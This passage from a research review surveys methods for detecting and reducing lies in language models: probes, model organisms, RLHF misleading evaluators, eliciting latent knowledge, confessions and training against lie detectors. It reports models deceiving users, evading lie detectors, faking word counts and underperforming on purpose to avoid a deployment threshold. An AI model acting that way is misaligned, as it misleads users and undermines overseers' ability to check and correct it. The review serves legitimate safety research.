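Suppose the probe starts with p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.8. The consistency loss is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25. At p⁺ = 0.05 and p⁻ = 0.95, the total is only 0.0025. CCS's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which for this last pair is a 5 per cent probability of "yes".

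Swapping the two numbers gives the same loss, so the method sorts the statements into two groups without establishing which is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. On that basis, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The result most relevant to lying came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When they put wrongly answered questions in its prompt, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but that of CCS did not.

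A probe could reach a loss of zero by detecting whether a statement ends in "Yes", since that flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions just as truth does. CCS tries to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each one, and likewise for "No". According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), this removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either. It could be popular opinion, as Levinstein and Herrmann warned, since a probe for that would also have a low loss.

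Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that models represent truth along a direction in their activations. The simplest way to find this direction is to average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. The difference gives one weight per activation, and a new statement's truth score is the weighted sum of its activations. Later researchers answered the objection about negation by adding negated sentences to the training data. Another remedy, by Bürger and colleagues, uses one direction for truth and a second for whether the sentence is negated, as Moustafa, Feser and Mai describe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026).

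### Deception probes and false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained a probe to detect deception instead of truth. They paired factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and fitted the probe to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. To judge an answer, they averaged the probe's scores over the answer's tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless answers.

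Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the answers, although the probe classifies each answer by its average token score. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on role-play lies from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

When lies are rare, even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can flag far more honest answers than lies. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. A detector that catches 73 per cent of lies flags 73 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. A reviewer who checks every flag finds about one lie in every 15 flagged answers, and 27 lies go unflagged. The detector's balanced accuracy is still 0.86, because that measure gives lies and honest answers equal weight regardless of how many there are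 of each. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent for half of the flagged answers to be lies. A detector like this can help a reviewer decide which answers to check first, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that an answer is a lie.

### Checking that the test model is lying

To test a detector, researchers need answers that they know to be lies. Models will lie when instructed to, but a more worrying case is a model that learned to lie in training. Researchers imitate this case with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave badly. But a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words by reflex. In either case, a detector that does not flag the answer would be right, but the test would count it as wrong.

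Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models. One type treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating her words into French, but if she asks about her gender, it says it has no information. The researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief. They also set new tasks that drew on the belief without asking about it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60 per cent of these tasks with one base model and 78 per cent with the other.

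The researchers acknowledge that this approach is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

They compared four detectors: the chain-of-thought judge, the unrelated questions, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a new "Did-You-Lie" probe. The new probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes or no. With prompted lies, they tested 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. On the trained liars, the three that do not read the reasoning did much worse, as these medians show:

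| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still gave many lies higher scores than honest answers, but with a threshold set on ordinary answers it barely separated the two. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

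They also instructed an ordinary Qwen model, with no special training, to keep the user's gender secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these lies, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the trained version. The other probe and the unrelated questions were close to chance even without fine-tuning, which suggests that they cannot detect this kind of lie.

### Why detectors fail on new kinds of lie

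Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work across different kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models generated. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on that dataset, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

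High scores on that dataset can also be misleading, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies in it were denials of knowledge. Just checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared lies with honest denials that used exactly the same words. They built a direction from questions the model could and could not answer, and it clearly separated the lies from the honest denials on only two of the four models.

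Moustafa and colleagues tried six kinds of probe on four of the datasets and got average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48. A probe trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contain something that separates lies from honest answers within each dataset, but it may be a quirk of that dataset rather than a sign of lying.

Fine-tuning a whole model as a detector has the same weakness. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies in 12 settings, some of them taken from MASK, and trained Gemma models on half the types of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than prompting the model without training. The detectors worked on new lies that resembled those in the training data. Training on one false claim of inability helped to catch deliberately bad chess moves, but training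 on factual lies did not help with role-play. Labeling errors may explain some of the failure, because about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what probes detect instead of lies. They had three models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes could tell the two sets of answers apart, but they could have done so by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and that of a Goldowsky-Dill probe from 0.86 to 0.44.

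They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: a likely answer, the character's belief, or obedience to instructions. In the obedience test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception got the belief test entirely backwards.

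A new probe, whose training included instructions to give wrong answers, passed all three tests and scored 0.98 on the shared instructions. Other confounders probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the Did-You-Lie probe passed the three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the shared instructions. The labels are also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant believes. But if a role-playing model is like an actor, a probe that follows the character's beliefs has not missed a lie, although the user still receives a false answer.

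Models may still have a general representation of truth despite these failures. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that activations contain some directions common to many kinds of truth and others specific to one kind, and that a probe trained on one kind picks up a mixture of both. In their experiments, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

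That reconciles the earlier successes with the failures, but it helps less in practice, because the training data had to include every kind of lie in the test. The general direction also does not clearly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use its marks of truth. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

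The models in these experiments were not trying to evade the detectors. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to do so, which evaded the paper's activation-based detector. The paper recommends using the detector alongside other checks in an audit.

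## Training a model to lie less

Developers would rather have a model that lies less than have to detect its lies. The obvious way to get one is to reward true answers during training, but this only works if the people giving the rewards can tell which answers are true.

### How RLHF can reward a convincing error

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters often can't tell whether an answer is correct. They applied ordinary RLHF to two models of about 7 billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

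For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated their evaluators, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

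They then had 35 experienced readers judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing and engineering students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned more money, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of outputs they accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. They also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

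| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise cannot be explained by a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators also spent at least as much time on the later outputs. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

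The study shows that RLHF can make false answers harder to catch, whatever their cause. It does not show that the models lied, because nobody checked whether they gave the right answer in a neutral setting. A probing method that almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model trained to write them was little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained models.

### The diamond in the vault

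Better raters would help only with questions that people can answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask how to get honest answers to the questions they can't. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video people like best. In one predicted video, the diamond appears safe only because a thief has taken it and tampered with the camera. The AI has to account for the tampering to predict that video, so in some sense it knows about the theft.

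The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

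When people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe. If raters make mistakes during training, the human simulator earns more reward than the direct translator because it repeats those mistakes.

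Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better training data and looked for any case in which each would fail:

1. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then supplies the true answers. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. It does not catch one that simulates a very thorough person who checks every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.
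2. AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that they can label harder cases. But explaining a discovery to people may take much more computing power than making it, so the vault's AI could stay ahead of them.
3. People adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model might not contain anything corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and people could not use it to answer the question.

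In 2021 the three researchers hoped for significant progress within a year, but the problem is still open. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes an entry using pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in only one. A human simulator has to answer the same way for both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn that reward by responding to some other difference between the two worlds. ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach that looks for cases where the AI predicts a normal video for an abnormal reason.

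*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. If evaluators make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, a fully capable model will simulate the evaluators. Even if they make no mistakes during training, the model may still learn to simulate them if they would make mistakes on some other kind of case. The proof does not show how likely this is. It also assumes that the training method does not favour some equally capable models over others, so a method that favours honest ones, perhaps by examining their activations, could still work.

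Existing methods are not reliable enough for this yet. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn from easy labelled questions and methods that use no labels, such as CCS. They made the data harder in three ways:

- They added a feature more noticeable than truth, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one solution to a maths problem.
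- They used training sets in which nearly all the examples were correct, or nearly all were incorrect.
- They mixed maths problems with political value statements, which have no factual answer.

No method reliably did well on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that when deployed it can answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model might still learn to simulate a better-informed human.

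### Instructions and examples

Other remedies aim only to get a model to state more of the knowledge it already has. The ones that take the least work change only the prompt. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) compared many remedies on Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. These models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. Unlike most model organisms, which are trained for experiments, they learned this behaviour in a developer's ordinary training.

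The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 that GPT-5.2 had written, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. Another model then checked which facts each answer stated, left out or contradicted. The researchers chose questions that often produced falsehoods, so the scores don't show how often these models lie in general.

The best instruction for Qwen3-32B was to be completely honest and never withhold facts. The best one for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was to act as a neutral encyclopedia, and the benefit differed greatly between the two models. Letting the models reason before answering made no significant difference to their honesty.

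Two other changes to the prompt worked better. One was to put 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions before the new question. The other was to remove the chat format and have the model continue a document that contrasted a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". Both also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

Unrelated chat examples also raised the scores noticeably, so the original examples may not work by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with earlier conversation may be enough to weaken the censorship. An honesty prompt has failed if unrelated text of the same length works just as well, or if the model still changes its answers under pressure.

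### Shifting activations

Developers can also change a model's activations while it writes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) does this in four steps:

1. Collect questions with answers that people have labelled true or false.
2. Feed them to the model and train a probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another.
3. Keep the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and find the direction θ in each that points from false to true.
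4. As the model writes each token, add α × σ × θ to the output of each chosen head. Here σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along θ, and α sets the strength of the push.

On TruthfulQA, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early chat model, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. A stronger intervention made answers more truthful but less helpful. The directions came from other questions in the same benchmark, and TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy, so the gain is not evidence that the model lies less. Showing that would require a lower lie rate on a test like MASK that isn't simply due to the model becoming evasive.

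Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) aimed at honesty more directly in *Representation Engineering*. Like the Goldowsky-Dill probe, their method uses statements paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive to find a direction in the model's activations. Developers then push the activations along that direction instead of just reading them.

Ren and colleagues found that representation engineering improved honesty on MASK, though only modestly for Llama-2 models. On the censored models, steering of this kind was not among the most reliable methods. The steering direction could also represent obedience instead of honesty, as it did for some lie-detection probes. Steering along it could then make a model more willing to follow an instruction to lie, which would raise its lie rate on MASK.

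### Fine-tuning on honest answers

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of fine-tuning models on general honesty data. The data includes conversations in which the model answers honestly although the prompt encourages deception, and others in which the model deceives the user and then admits it. The model is trained to produce only the honest replies. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that this raised honesty from 27 to 65 per cent across five test settings. Those results come from model organisms, and Cooney and colleagues found that such models often do not clearly believe the opposite of what they say. Some of the improvement may therefore be a change in how the models talk rather than a reduction in lying.

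Testing on censored models avoids part of that problem. Casademunt and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted the facts that a model stated correctly more often than it contradicted. Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of such facts from 26 to 73 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The training data did not mention the censored topics, so the model must already have known these facts.

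Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, though less than training on honesty data did. Further training of any kind may partly undo the censorship. But honesty fell when the researchers used the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek, so the choice of data matters. No method they tried removed all the falsehoods.

The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a more discouraging result. It describes training a model on answers with either true or false labels, then testing it on unrelated material, including the 90 censorship questions. The training changed the model's behaviour by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. Developers who use honesty data should therefore train a second copy of the model on similar but dishonest data, because if both copies improve equally, the improvement did not come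 from the data's honesty.

### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a model to report honestly on its answer afterwards, without trying to change the answer itself. A system message asks the model for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

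In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that did not have those lengths, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

A model could presumably lie in its confession too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the confession's reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10 per cent of the time, while a trick passes 50 per cent of the time. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. The confession's judge might also accept a false denial half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

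An experiment with the word-count task supports this. OpenAI trained the model's answers and confessions against a weak judge that was bad at counting. The answers fooled the judge more and more often, but the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

OpenAI then tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all its answers, including those in which it behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers, that rate would mean it failed to confess to more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

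A more basic objection is that a model may not know why it acted as it did. The judge has no record of the true reason, so it can only reward an explanation that the evidence seems to support. The conversation usually shows what the model did but may contain nothing about why, and training could then reward a plausible explanation even if it is false.

Barak and colleagues report results that fit this concern. In one test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the cases marked as failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit. They also tested whether a monitor could tell that something like a hint had influenced an answer, and in many cases it did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They suggest that a model may have some insight into its earlier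 reasoning because it can still draw on the same activations, but they have not yet measured how much this helps.

Testers can check confessions about actions against session logs. To check confessions about reasons, they can add a hint to some prompts but not others. If the hint changes the answers but the confessions don't mention it, they have failed to reveal the reason. Testers should also look for false confessions. One censored model, which had no confession training, admitted to inaccuracy or bias more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

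Confessions also don't stop a model from misleading the user in its main answer. Neither does *Split Personality Training* (2026), which adds a second, "honest" persona to review what the main model has written. The persona's extra weights stay switched off until the review.

### Training with a lie detector

Training with a lie detector targets the model's main answer, but it may teach the model to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply tells the finance chief that nothing unusual has happened.

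They trained a probe on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that cheap raters prefer a lie if nobody points it out, while careful, expensive raters review anything the probe flags. They therefore set the reward at 1 for a truthful reply, −1 for a lie the probe caught and 2 for a lie it missed. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will be caught gets an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. This exceeds the reward for honesty only if the probe catches less than a third of lies.

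In practice, some models became mostly deceptive even when the probe caught well over half of the lies in the dataset, because they learned to write the kind it missed. Three conditions made honesty more likely:

- The detector caught a large share of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend more than 90 per cent.
- The model learned from a fixed set of replies. Models that wrote their own replies during training could try different lies and find out which ones the detector missed.
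- Training penalised the model for moving away from an honest starting version. It maximised R − β × D, where R is the reward, D measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a weaker detector, a small β led to lies that the detector missed, while a large β kept the model mostly honest.

These results come from one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The detector's training examples also resembled the ones it was tested on, which made detection easier than it would be in practice. Detectors do much worse on new kinds of lie, so a developer may not know whether one really catches 90 per cent of lies. A model trained against a detector could also start to mislead by omission, since, as Anthropic notes, a lie detector scores only what a model asserts.

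A detector set to its training threshold cannot show whether the method has worked, because a model that has learned to evade it writes lies that score below that threshold. Cundy and Gleave found that many of one such model's lies still scored much higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also flag more honest answers. They measured honesty by having GPT-4o compare each reply with the facts in the prompt, and its verdicts matched human labels 91 per cent of the time. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of training. If that monitor or a check against the facts finds lies that the training detector misses, the model has learned to evade the detector.
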